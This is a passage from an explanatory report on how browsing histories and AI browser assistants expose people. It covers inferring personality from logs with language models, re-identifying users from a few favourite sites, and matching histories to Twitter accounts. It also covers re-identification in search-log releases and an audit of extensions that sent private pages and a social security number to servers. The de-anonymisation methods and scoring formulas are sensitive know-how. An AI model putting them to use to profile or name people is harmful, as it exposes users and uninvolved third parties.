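Demographic facts are easier to predict than personality partly because they are easier to measure. People report their age consistently, while their trait scores shift a little each time they take the questionnaire. Another reason is that companies build sites for particular groups. In the American data, Pinterest and a Target shopping app were among the strongest signs of gender, and Snapchat indicated that someone was between 18 and 24.

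Moral values are harder to infer from browsing history. Kalimeri and colleagues suggest that people express them only on certain occasions, and more often in words than by visiting a site. If one person reads an article about a strike in sympathy and another reads it in anger, their histories would record the same visit.

Openness is easier to infer from visited pages than the other traits because it partly describes what people like to read and look at. An interest in poetry or philosophy, for example, is nearly part of the trait's definition, and it leads people directly to pages on those subjects. Agreeableness is mostly about how people treat each other, and a list of pages contains little evidence of that. Conscientiousness may show more in when people browse than in which pages they visit, which would fit the importance of morning activity in Park and colleagues' results.

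The audience data from 2012 also suggest this. Average openness varied most from site to site, and average agreeableness varied least. But the differences were small, and the evidence for openness is much weaker than the evidence for gender. Openness was the only Big Five trait that Hofmann and colleagues modelled, and it did not stand out from the other traits in Lien and colleagues' study.

Social media studies don't clearly show which trait is easiest to predict either. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, which pooled the results of earlier studies. The average correlations were 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness, and the differences between traits were too small to be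 reliable. Extraversion is probably relatively easy to predict from social media because they record how sociable people are. It may be harder to predict from visited pages, since much of a browsing history is solitary reading.

### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation describes a whole group. To see what it means for one person, suppose that a model only has to decide whether someone is above or below the median on a trait. If predicted and measured scores are normally distributed, the share of people it places on the correct side is:

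share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The formula comes from the geometry of a scatter plot in which each person is a point. The horizontal position is the predicted score, and the vertical position is the part of the measured score that the prediction misses. When both have the same spread, the points form a round cloud. One line through its centre separates high predictions from low ones, and another separates high measured scores from low ones. The model misclassifies the people in the two wedges between these lines.

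At r = 0 the lines cross at right angles, so the wedges contain half of the points and the model does no better than chance. The angle between the lines is arccos(r), which shrinks as r rises, so the wedges contain a share of arccos(r) ÷ π. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the formula.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Correct side of the median | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2% | 55% | Interest in politics, from site categories |
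| 0.28 | 8% | 59% | Openness from search histories, average of 100 versions |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% | Agreeableness from news reading, converted from AUC |
| 0.40 | 16% | 63% | Extraversion from social media, average of many studies |
| 0.59 | 35% | 70% | Openness from search histories, selected model |

A model whose predictions correlate with extraversion at r = 0.3 places about 60 people in 100 in the correct half of the population, compared with 50 by chance. An assistant that told everyone in the predicted lower half that they were introverted would be wrong about four in ten of them. Most of the mistakes would involve people near the middle, whom neither "introverted" nor "extraverted" describes well.

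More detailed predictions are no more reliable. If someone's predicted score is one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of their real score is only 0.3 standard deviations above average. The range of plausible scores for that person is still 95% as wide as it would be without browsing data.

The formula can also be used in reverse to check surprising results. Park and colleagues' 75% accuracy for conscientiousness would require a correlation of about 0.71. They report that when people took a Spanish Big Five questionnaire twice, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.84. The headers of a phone's internet traffic are unlikely to predict conscientiousness about as well as an earlier score on the same questionnaire does, so the true accuracy is probably a good deal lower.

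### Sorting millions of people

A company choosing whom to show an advert doesn't need to be right about each person. Suppose it ranks ten million users by extraversion, using predictions that correlate at 0.3 with their actual extraversion, and selects the top million. About 216,000 of them would belong to the most extraverted tenth, more than double the 100,000 expected in a million users picked at random. The company would still be wrong about nearly four in five of the people it selected. These figures don't measure whether adverts matched to personality change what people do.

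Ranking users costs the company little once it has the model, because it needs questionnaire answers only from the people it trains the model on. Yamashita and colleagues say they built their model because giving a personality test to every user of a service would cost too much.

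## Do language models read personality better?

On the evidence so far, language models do not read personality better than the trained models described above when they work from a record of what someone looked at. In a 2026 test on 46 online shoppers, giving everybody the group's average scores was more accurate than using the language model's predictions. Language models are easier to use, because nobody has to collect questionnaire answers first, and they write their conclusions in fluent sentences with reasons.

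### What changes when a language model reads the log

A developer can give a language model a browsing log and ask how extraverted the person is. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the prompt includes no solved examples of the task. This makes trait inference easy to add to a product, since one more sentence in a prompt can be enough.

A language model can also write any statement about a person, whereas a model trained to predict particular traits returns a score for each. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that observes someone's screen or email and writes such statements, each with a confidence score and a short explanation. While one of the authors was writing the paper, the system wrote that the author was resolving an advisor's comments (confidence 0.7) and struggling with the technical evaluation (0.5).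 Eighteen participants judged statements the system had drawn from their own email and rated 76% of them accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence.

Those results are encouraging for statements about what a person is doing or planning, because the participants could check them against their own knowledge. Traits are harder to check, and the model's explanations don't help much, because they are also generated text and may have little to do with how the model reached its conclusion. One system inferred that a shopper "values subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony" after the shopper chose a "Cashmere Vanilla" air freshener in a decorative holder from eight options. That inference is plausible, but the shopper may simply have liked vanilla.

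### From clicks to a personality in five stages

The air freshener example comes from *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The researchers, at the bank JPMorganChase, asked a language model which beliefs would best explain the observed actions, reversing the usual order of predicting actions from beliefs.

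Chen and colleagues used a public dataset from *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues asked 84 Amazon customers to shop as usual for four weeks with a Chrome extension installed. The extension logged clicks, scrolling and typed text, saved the contents of each page, and occasionally asked people why they had just done something. Participants also answered questions about their shopping habits and Big Five traits, and could take part in an interview. Fifty-one of them recorded at least one shopping session, and Chen and colleagues used the 46 with complete profiles.

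This log is more detailed than a browsing history, which doesn't record the products a person saw and ignored, but it covers only one shop.

The language model, Claude Opus 4.6, processed each person's log in five stages:

1. **Summarise.** The model turns each click or search into a sentence, such as "User selected the 'Cedar Wood (Square Ceramic)' color option." Fixed rules handle scrolling and page changes.
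2. **Perceive.** From the saved page, the model lists what the person could have chosen instead, and separates close alternatives from irrelevant items.
3. **Infer.** The model writes several possible beliefs behind each action, then several for the whole session. One session with a search for a bicycle light and a comparison of handlebar tapes led to the description "dedicated cyclist who prioritizes safety".
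4. **Optimise.** Software removes near-duplicates and keeps up to 50 varied statements per person, from between 337 and 3,167 candidates.
5. **Synthesise.** The model writes seven different personality descriptions that could each explain the remaining statements, scores the traits for each one, and rates how strong the evidence is.

In the third stage, every belief must refer to the chosen option and a rejected one. This makes it harder for the model to invent evidence, but the model can still misinterpret real evidence. The fourth stage favours unusual statements over common ones, so a single odd purchase may count for more than a habit. Firefox's page ranking has a similar weakness.

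The final score for each trait is a weighted average of the seven scores and a published population average:

final score = (sum of weight × score for each description + prior strength × population average) ÷ (sum of weights + prior strength)

The prior strength rises when the evidence is weak. Suppose the seven descriptions give a weighted average of 2.0 for extraversion, and the population average is 3.2. If the weights add up to 2 and the prior strength is also 2, the final score is (2 × 2.0 + 2 × 3.2) ÷ 4 = 2.6. With stronger evidence, where the weights add up to 6 and the prior strength is 0.5, the score would be about 2.1.

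### Less accurate than the group's average

Chen and colleagues compared the predictions with the shoppers' own trait scores, on a scale of 1 to 5. They also tested two simpler ways of using the language model. In direct inference, the model read one personality description and estimated the scores. In the questionnaire method, it played the role of the person described and answered 90 personality questions. The table shows the average error and the average correlation across the five traits.

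| Method | Average error | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 1.495 | – |
| Always 3, the middle of the scale | 1.022 | – |
| Direct inference | 0.945 | −0.008 |
| Questionnaire method | 0.945 | −0.103 |
| Published population averages | 0.836 | – |
| Seven descriptions combined | 0.762 | 0.103 |
| The 46 shoppers' own averages | 0.662 | – |

(The paper's text swaps the two negative correlations in one place. These are the figures from its results table.)

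The seven-description method beat the published averages, which use no shopping data, but not the group's own averages. A real product would not know the group's averages in advance, so Chen and colleagues treat them as an ideal to aim for. Even so, assigning everyone the group's five average scores would have produced smaller errors than analysing about 275 actions per person.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that their method closes 88% of the gap between random guessing and the group's averages, but random guessing is a very weak comparison. By the same calculation, the published averages close 79% of the gap.

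The correlation is a better test of whether the method can tell people apart. It is only 0.103, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.26, so the true value could be zero. By the median formula used earlier, a correlation of 0.103 would place about 53% of people in the correct half for a trait, and the top of the interval would place 58%.

Extraversion had the highest correlation, at 0.28, with a p-value of 0.06, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur 6% of the time if there were no real relationship. But with five independent traits, a method with no skill would do this well on at least one of them in about a quarter of studies. Four traits had positive correlations, and emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, had a negative one.

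### Persona bias

Both simpler methods did worse than the published averages, even though the language model had information about each shopper. Chen and colleagues attribute this to persona bias, the model's tendency to turn ambiguous behaviour into a stereotype. For example, it may score a careful shopper as an anxious introvert. Someone who compares three products and reads the reviews might be anxious, but might also be short of money, knowledgeable about the product, or buying for someone fussy. Because the stereotype is coherent, the model gives a score far from the middle of the scale, and the error is large when the person is fairly average.

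Asking for seven descriptions counteracts this because the model has to generate other explanations, including ones that point to the opposite trait. When the descriptions disagree, averaging them gives a more moderate result.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from this, because the researchers did not test it separately from the method's other part, which mixes in population averages. Mixing in averages would reduce the error of almost any overconfident prediction. It is less likely to explain the better correlation on its own, because mixing the same average into everyone's score in the same proportion leaves the correlation unchanged. But the proportion varied from person to person, so the mixing could have affected the correlation too.

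The correlations are too weak to support their further claim that the simpler methods were systematically wrong. They call those methods' predictions "anti-correlated" with the measured traits, but a correlation of −0.008 is practically zero, and with 46 people, −0.103 could easily be due to chance. The size of the errors and the reversed predictions for emotional stability are clearer evidence of persona bias.

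The correction leaves predictions clustered near the middle, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the method reveals little about people with unusually high or low scores, for whom a personality profile would be most informative.

The system is also expensive. Profiling one person took about 622 requests to the language model and 14.5 million input tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), which came to about $79 at April 2026 prices. Profiling the ten million users in the earlier advertising example would cost around $790 million. Chen and colleagues had not tried to make the system efficient. Reconstructing the pages in the second stage used about 96% of the input, and reusing work between actions on the same page would save much of that.

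### Interests are easier than traits

The same profiles were more useful for predicting what people would shop for. Chen and colleagues built profiles for 27 shoppers from 70% of their sessions, then predicted which of 11 product categories would appear in the rest. They scored the ranked predictions using NDCG, which is higher when correct answers are nearer the top and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | Ranking score (NDCG) |
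|---|---|
| Most popular categories overall | 0.581 |
| The person's own most frequent categories | 0.615 |
| Language model reasoning step by step over the raw log | 0.658 |
| Profile from the five stages | 0.701 |

Here the profile beat the group-wide guess, which it failed to do for personality. Counting a person's past categories also beat that guess, so the counts alone contained much of the information. Someone who looked for bicycle parts one week is quite likely to look for them again, but looking for a bicycle light has no such direct link to agreeableness.

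The sample is small, with 27 people. On an easier measure, the method got at least one of its top three categories right for everyone, but naming the most popular categories achieved the same for 24 of them.

The researchers also predicted answers to 12 questions about shopping attitudes, such as whether a person does a lot of research before buying. They report 76.6% accuracy, against 71.9% for direct inference and 72.5% for the questionnaire method. This measure gives partial credit, so an answer one point off on the five-point scale still scores 75%. By the same formula, the personality predictions would score 81%, so the 76.6% figure is not evidence that attitudes are easier to predict than traits. The improvement over the simpler methods does suggest that the profile contained some useful information about attitudes.

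In another test, the model had to predict a shopper's exact next action. It was right 25.7% of the time with the profile inferred from browsing and 19.1% with no profile. A description based on the person's interview and measured personality did not help, as the model was then right 17.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues caution that the inferred profiles may have had an advantage because they describe specific shopping episodes, a format that suits the task.

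### Chats and posts contain a person's own words

Language models have done better at judging personality when they read what people write. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), trait scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from Facebook status updates correlated with people's own scores at an average of 0.29. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.44 when a chatbot steered the conversation towards personality, and 0.22 when the conversation was more natural.

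Language models have done less well in other tests on people's own words. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models the transcripts of 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, and concluded that the models had limited ability to infer traits from natural speech. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested GPT-4 and four small open models on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable. More detailed prompts gave fewer unusable answers but made the models predict too often that a trait was present. These are older models, and newer ones may do better.

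In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, text similar to what a browser assistant collects. They trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to sort people into three levels for each trait, rather than asking a general model to judge the conversations. Their method therefore still needs questionnaire answers for training.

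The trained models did better than chance in several cases. For extraversion, accuracy was 44% above the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, which would be about 48% correct if the baseline was a one-in-three guess. Desmarais reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the highest accuracy was 61% and that longer histories gave better results. The 61% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people were in the largest of the three groups, since always guessing that group could also give a high score.

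The models were best at agreeableness and emotional stability and did poorly on conscientiousness. Browsing data gave nearly the opposite results. Park and colleagues' network data revealed nothing about agreeableness or neuroticism, and the shopping model got emotional stability backwards. Agreeableness and emotional stability probably show more in what people write than in the pages they open. An assistant that combines chats with browsing, as the newer version of Firefox's Smart Window does, may have better evidence about traits than one that sees only the history.

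In *The Neighborhood* (2026), Yu, Símon and Wilson showed how little activity a model needs to produce a profile. In their study, 262 people spent at least five minutes on a simulated social network, where they could set up a profile, post, comment, and like or follow other users, all of whom were bots. Afterwards, 218 of them received a report about themselves from GPT-4o, which correctly identified gender for 78% and age group for 43%.

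Some of this was disclosed rather than inferred, because several participants had typed their region into their profile. The reports also described personality, but the researchers checked those descriptions only by asking participants how accurate they seemed. People readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves, so their approval is weak evidence. Participants who did more on the site rated their reports slightly higher (correlation 0.09).

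Adverts are closer to a browsing history, because they contain none of the user's words. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of more than 435,000 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. The model correctly identified gender for 75% of users, age bracket (out of seven) for 41%, and party preference for 40%. It identified the right income bracket for only 9%, about the same as always choosing the most common one. Its accuracy on employment was 62%, but always answering "full-time" would have been right 57% of the time.

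Six people also judged 100 short sessions of adverts. Without any training for the task, the best language model was about as good as they were on gender (76% against 74%) and better on education (51% against 34%). However, Facebook had chosen the adverts using its own data about each user, which made the guesses easier. The study did not test personality.

### Models small enough to run on the device

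Most of these studies used large models on a company's servers. A model that runs on the person's own device has to be much smaller. Bartkowiak and Podstawski (2025), in *EdgeWisePersona*, measured how much less accurate smaller models are. They used a language model to create 200 fictional people, each with about four household routines, and 50 conversations between each person and a smart home. A routine might be dimming the lights and turning on the heating on rainy evenings. Other models then had to work out the routines from the conversations alone.

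The exact-match score counts only routines that are correct in every detail. The overlap score (Jaccard similarity) is the number of details the predicted and true routines share, divided by the number of distinct details in either.

| Model | Type | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Large | 44% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | Large | 35% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Large | 27% | 82% |
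| Gemma 3 4B | Small | 2% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Small | About 0% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Small | About 0% | 40% |
| Phi-4-mini | Small | About 0% | 23% |

The exact-match column exaggerates the difference. An average routine has about 13 details, and one mistake makes the whole routine count as wrong. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 94% of details right would reproduce about 45% of routines perfectly, while one that got 75% right would reproduce only 2%. The best small model therefore recovered a good part of each profile but almost always got something wrong. Such errors may be tolerable in a profile of interests, but not in an alarm setting.

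A newer test suggests that small models have improved, although the two tests are not directly comparable. *LogToPersona* (Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026), a Samsung study, created 1,600 fictional people, each with a one-day log of phone activity. Nine open models with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) then filled in a profile of each person that included occupation, routines, spending and hobbies. On full logs they scored between 69 and 77 out of 100, and size made little difference. Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest, scored 75, and the best 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.

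Memory was the main obstacle. A model needs memory for its parameters and for a working record of the text it is processing, which grows with the length of the text. One day's log averaged about 30,000 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, a model of modest size, the parameters took 2.2 GB in compressed form and the working record took 4.1 GB. The total, 6.3 GB, is well over the 4 GB that the researchers considered a generous limit for one process on a phone. The phone's operating system shuts down a process that needs too much memory.

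To solve this, they deleted log entries that were nearly the same as earlier ones. This shortened the logs by 61% and cut Qwen3-4B's memory use to 3.8 GB, while its score only fell from 69.8 to 69.7. Gemma 4 E2B needed only about 1 GB even with the full log. These memory figures are calculated and leave out some overhead, so real phones would need more.

Deleting repeated entries is risky for an interest profile, which depends on repetition. Alajrami and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest keeping a count of the deleted entries.

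Both tests used invented people, which limits what we can conclude from them. A language model wrote each log to fit a given profile, so the logs contained clues that matched the profile, whereas real logs are messier. Invented data may also hide persona bias. If the model that writes the logs and the model that reads them share a stereotype about careful shoppers, the stereotype will count as a correct answer. The Samsung researchers told their model to avoid stereotypes, but they generated the logs with a Gemma 4 model, and two of the nine models they tested were others from the same family.

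Neither test measured Big Five traits, and the Samsung study did not include the large commercial models. On traits, Di Cursi and colleagues found that small open models sometimes came close to GPT-4, but mainly because GPT-4 was also unreliable and often refused to answer.

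## Can a history identify its owner or name other people?

A browsing history can usually do both. Most people's favourite sites form a combination that nobody around them shares, and a raw history often contains the owner's name. It also contains the names of people the owner has looked up, written to or worked with.

The terms "unique", "identifiable" and "named" are often confused. A history is unique if no other history in the same collection matches it. Its owner is identifiable if somebody could use other information to connect the history to that person, and named once somebody has made the connection and knows who it is. Someone who holds a thousand different anonymous histories knows only that they probably belong to a thousand people. But a tracker can do a lot without a name. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues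 (2026) point out that European data protection guidelines accept that recognising the same person from one visit to the next may count as identification.

### Four favourite sites

Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, tested how distinctive browsing histories were among 2,148 Germans who let a research panel record their browsing throughout October 2018. The data covered 9.2 million visits to 49,918 sites. The researchers reduced each history to a short, unordered list of the person's most visited sites. Four sites were enough to make 95% of the lists unique in the data. Age, sex, education and income made little difference.

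Fewer than four sites were often enough to identify someone. The researchers picked sites at random from a person's top five and, after each pick, ruled out everyone whose top five did not include that site. On average, 2.45 picks left only the right person. Even when the researchers kept only visits to the 100 most popular sites, 82% of people still had a unique top five.

These results measure uniqueness within a group of 2,148 users, although the paper describes them as identifying or "unmasking" users. The panel company had removed names and email addresses beforehand, and nobody tried to find out who the participants were.

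### Why so few sites are enough

Information theory measures evidence in bits, and each bit halves the number of people who fit. Picking one person out of a crowd of N takes log₂(N) bits, which is about 11 for the German panel. For the 458 million inhabitants of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), it is about 28.8. A visited site provides

information = log₂(1 ÷ share of people who visit it)

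An invented person visits four sites:

| Site | Share of people who visit it | Information |
|---|---|---|
| A popular video site | 1 in 2 | 1.0 bit |
| A regional newspaper | 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits |
| A beekeeping forum | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| A village choir's website | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits |

The total is 34.2 bits, more than enough to single out one person in the area. The choir's website alone provides almost half of those bits.

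The bits can be added up only if the visits are independent, which they rarely are. If everyone who visits the choir's website also reads the regional newspaper, the newspaper adds no information. The other three sites provide 27.6 bits, which leaves about two people. One more site in the history that a tenth of the population visits would usually separate them.

A bigger crowd offers little protection because doubling it adds only one bit to the information needed to identify someone. In the German data, 2.45 sites provided 11 bits, or about 4.5 bits each. At that rate, six or seven sites would single out a person among 458 million, although the real number would be higher because people's favourite sites overlap. On a small scale, Oliveira and colleagues found that uniqueness fell slightly as they added users, and that adding a fifth site to the list made up for the drop.

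### How long the pattern lasts

A unique pattern is only useful for tracking if it persists. The earliest large study, from 2012, found that 97% of browsing fingerprints were unique but only 38% of those it could check were stable over time, according to Olejnik (2020), one of the researchers. In *Replication*, Mozilla researchers Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020) repeated the work with two weeks of data from about 52,000 Firefox users and found that 99% of profiles were unique. From one period to another, they could recognise only about half of the people who had visited at least 50 different sites, but over 80% of those who had visited at least 150.

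Oliveira and colleagues split ten hours of each person's browsing in half and counted a match if both halves gave exactly the same list of top sites. The lists matched for 60% of people with five sites on the list, 80% with ten and 90% with fifteen. The increase is hard to explain, because the last places on a longer list depend on one or two visits and should change more easily, so the percentages warrant some caution. The researchers tested only neighbouring periods and make no claim about longer ones.

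*Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) provides the best evidence on longer periods. It used 25 months of data from a Japanese security toolbar with about 150,000 users a day. A neural network learned which sites each user tended to visit, then tried to match a later day of browsing to the right user. Its accuracy was measured by an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the model makes no false matches and misses nobody. With 25,000 users, the score was 0.57 with no gap between the training data and the test, and 0.34 with a gap of 540 days.

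After a year and a half, the model therefore failed more often than it succeeded, but it still narrowed the search a great deal. The right person ranked 422nd on average among the 25,000 users without a gap, and 1,784th after 540 days, which is still in the top 8%. Longer observation helped. In a separate test that combined 50 days of browsing per person, the model identified the right user in 71.5% of cases.

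This matters for people who delete cookies or change their internet address to escape tracking. Within the first five page requests after such a change, a tracker could rule out, on average, about 78–85% of the other users. Regular visits to niche sites made people easier to recognise, while visits to a wider range of popular sites made them harder to recognise. Most users had at least one day when the model could not recognise them at all.

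The results may differ for other groups. The toolbar worked only with Internet Explorer on computers, which were often in offices, and the long-term test included only people who browsed regularly for the full two years. The researchers found similar patterns in shorter datasets from German and Italian universities, but they did not test phones.

### From a pattern to a name

All of these studies match one anonymous record to another. Attaching a name requires a second source that contains both the pattern and the name. *De-anonymizing Web Browsing Data with Social Networks* (Su, Shukla and colleagues, 2017) used Twitter as that source. People tend to click on links posted by accounts they follow, and hardly any two people follow the same set of accounts, so the links in someone's history point to the Twitter feed they came from.

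For each candidate account, the researchers calculated q, the share of the links in the history that had appeared in that account's feed, and p, the share that would appear there by chance. They estimated p from the number of accounts the candidate followed. The best match was the candidate with the highest score:

score = q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Suppose a history contains 30 links. Candidate A follows 300 accounts, so p is about 0.0001, and 15 of the links appeared in A's feed. Candidate B follows 30,000 accounts, so p is about 0.01, and 18 of the links appeared in B's feed. A scores 5.6 bits per link and B scores 3.0. A is the better match despite having fewer of the links, because a link is much more likely to appear in B's larger feed by chance.

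The researchers then asked volunteers to donate their recent Twitter links from Chrome. The top match, out of more than 300 million accounts, was correct for 268 (72%) of the 374 volunteers who reported back. That percentage leaves out 69 who did not report back and 87 whose histories contained too few useful links. Counting all of them as failures would lower the success rate to 51%. The volunteers were also unusually active on Twitter.

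Much of the success depended on how Twitter worked at the time. Its link shortener created a new address for every post, so a click revealed which post it came from. With the original addresses, accuracy fell to 49%. The researchers also had free search access from Twitter. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such matching is possible than of how often it would work today. Later work, including *Protecting User Privacy* (Beigi, Guo and colleagues, 2019), has tried to defeat such matching by adding decoy visits to the history.

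Someone with the raw history file rarely needs statistics like these to identify its owner. Full page addresses can contain usernames, email addresses and search terms, so Crichton and colleagues cut every address down to the site name before analysing it. They then replaced the site names with numbers, because the name of a personal website can also identify its owner. The browser on someone's laptop keeps the full addresses, and its history may include the owner's social media page and a webmail inbox whose title contains the owner's email address, as Nadia's does.

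### Search records without user names

Searches can identify the person who made them even after a company has removed the account name. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of usernames. Journalists traced one set to Thelma Arnold, partly through searches about her neighbourhood.

Two studies from November 2026 tested a much more careful release. The European Commission has ordered Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search records with competing search engines. Alphabet must remove user identifiers, exact times, and searches that contain rare names or identifiers, and it may link at most three related searches by one person.

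Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined six months of these search records from Ireland, about 4.9 billion searches. About 18% of the searches had wording that appeared only once. Combining the wording with the region, device type, language and day made 44% of the records unique.

d'Entremont and colleagues tried to identify people from their searches and rarely succeeded. They chose 98,501 real people in six countries, such as participants in conferences and sports events, and built profiles of them from public sources. They then looked for these people's searches, and Google's staff checked the suspected matches. The team correctly identified 0.094% of the people, or about 93. Each correct identification took about three hours of work and cost €105. The team considers this risk insignificant but warns that the cost is too low to deter anyone.

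Sánchez and colleagues are much more critical. They searched the records for phrases such as "my name" instead of starting from known people, and found hundreds of full names in Ireland and several thousand in Spain. By combining these with details such as birth years, they identified dozens of private individuals. Because they looked for the easiest cases, their work shows that the protections can fail, but not how often.

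We can't infer much from either result about how safe a complete browsing history would be. The search records were in fragments, and an attacker first had to work out which ones belonged together. In a browsing history, every search is already grouped with the same person's other searches and visits, with exact times.

### Other people in the history

A history also names people who have never used the browser. Social media sites put a person's name in the page title and often in the address, and searching for someone records their name. Webmail pages may show the subject of an open message, and online documents usually use the document's name as the page title.

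A single name reveals little, since people look up actors, politicians and strangers all the time. Repeated visits, combined with nearby records, can reveal a relationship. In this invented example, a language model reads a month of page titles and searches from a man called Daniel:

| Records in Daniel's history | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| 23 late-evening visits to Laura Brandt's photo page; a shared document called "Laura and Daniel: who keeps what"; a search about ending a joint tenancy | "Recently separated from Laura Brandt" |
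| Four visits to the page of Dr Ines Okafor, rheumatologist; a search for the side effects of methotrexate | "Patient of Dr Ines Okafor, probably for arthritis" |
| Six visits to the professional profile of Marcus Hale, who works at an energy company; an email titled "Second interview on Thursday" | "Interviewing for a job with Marcus Hale" |

No page states any of these relationships. The model infers from the visit counts which names probably matter to Daniel, and from the other records why they matter. It also uses general knowledge, such as that doctors prescribe methotrexate for arthritis.

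Each conclusion could also be wrong. Laura might be a flatmate who is moving out, the medicine might be for Daniel's mother, and the interview might be for a podcast. Daniel could correct these mistakes if he read his profile, but Laura couldn't because she doesn't know it exists.

Daniel agreed to the assistant's terms, but nobody asked Laura, Dr Okafor or Marcus. The profile still contains a claim about Laura's private life, and Marcus's employer may not want anyone to know that it is hiring. Laura can do little to prevent this. If she deletes her photo page, its title stays in Daniel's history, and any conclusion the model has already drawn from it stays in the profile. Her name can also leave the device, in a page title or in a statement attached to a question. Firefox has a rule against storing private people's names in memories, but the page titles it sends can still include them.

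The European Commission's order also does not cover these people. According to d'Entremont and colleagues, the Commission requires anonymity only for the person who searched and leaves the search engines that receive the records responsible for data about anyone else. Alphabet's filter may remove a rare name, but it keeps any name that appears in searches by at least 50 signed-in users over 13 months. The name of a teacher at a large school could easily meet that threshold, even if the teacher is not a public figure. Sánchez and colleagues say children, partners and other relatives are the most exposed.

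### How often would a model get this right?

Nobody appears to have measured how often a language model can extract private people's names from real browsing histories or correctly infer their relationship to the owner. This is partly because researchers remove identifying details to protect participants. The panel company removed names before Oliveira's team saw the data, and Crichton's team kept only coded site names.

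The nearest figure comes from the Commission's defence of its own rules. Sánchez and colleagues quote its estimate that anyone who assumed a name in a search was the searcher's own would be wrong "more than 99% of the time". The Commission meant this as reassurance that names rarely expose the searcher, but it also means that almost all the names people search for belong to somebody else. Many of those must be public figures, and the estimate does not separate them from ex-partners, doctors and colleagues.

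## What do other browser assistants collect and remember?

Firefox sends page titles and searches to a Mozilla server to write its memories. Other browser assistants often send more. When a user asks about a page, they typically send its contents to a company's server, and some also send questions or identifiers to analytics companies. There is less evidence that they build lasting profiles from browsing alone.

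Some browsers leaked people's histories before they had AI assistants. In 2022, *Not Your Average App* compared hundreds of Android browsers and found that some sent browsing histories to other companies. An assistant needs to read pages, so it is harder for users to tell necessary traffic from a leak.

### How researchers audited nine extensions

The most detailed evidence comes from *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium. The published version covers nine Chrome extensions. UC Davis' article about the study, also titled *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), lists them as Monica, Sider, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, HARPA AI, TinaMind and Copilot. An earlier version also covered Wiseone, and most of the detailed results come from that version. The extensions had between 30,000 and 4 million installations.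 The one called Copilot was among the smallest and is not the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser.

Extensions encrypt their traffic, so the researchers put a program called Mitmproxy between Chrome and the internet. They installed its certificate in Chrome so that the browser would trust it, which let Mitmproxy decrypt everything that passed through. The researchers could then read what each extension sent and to whom.

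The researchers started each experiment with a new Chrome profile and, where possible, a new account. Some extensions didn't accept temporary email addresses, so for these they reused a Google account and cleared its history between tests. They could not rule out that a company's server still had data from an earlier test.

To see what the extensions collected, the researchers visited 20 websites. Ten were public, such as CNN and Amazon. On the other ten, which included Gmail, Slack and a university health portal, they logged in with their own accounts. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then answer a question about it.

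### What the extensions sent

All of the extensions relied on language models running on remote servers. Nine of the original ten sent the question and information about the page to their makers' servers, which used a language model to answer. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent them directly to ChatGPT through the user's account.

HARPA AI collected the full page code on all 20 sites, including medical records, university grades and private messages. According to its Chrome Web Store page, it did not collect or sell user data. HARPA AI also included the user's name and location in the instructions it sent to the language model. Merlin, MaxAI, ChatGPT for Google and Monica also extracted page contents on all 20 sites.

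Merlin was the only assistant that also read what the user had typed into forms. On the US tax authority's website, it sent a social security number that a researcher had entered to check on a refund.

Perplexity's extension instead sent the page's address to Perplexity's server, which fetched the page itself. That server is not logged in as the user, so it gets only what anyone could see without the user's login. Perplexity still receives the address, which can contain a name or a search term. This finding may not apply to Comet, Perplexity's own browser, because a browser loads pages with the user's logins.

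The assistants gave incomplete or wrong answers about pages on Netflix, Tinder and the bank Chase because they failed to read parts of those pages that sit in a separate structure called the shadow DOM, not because of a privacy safeguard. As a safeguard, Wiseone asked for the user's consent on every new website.

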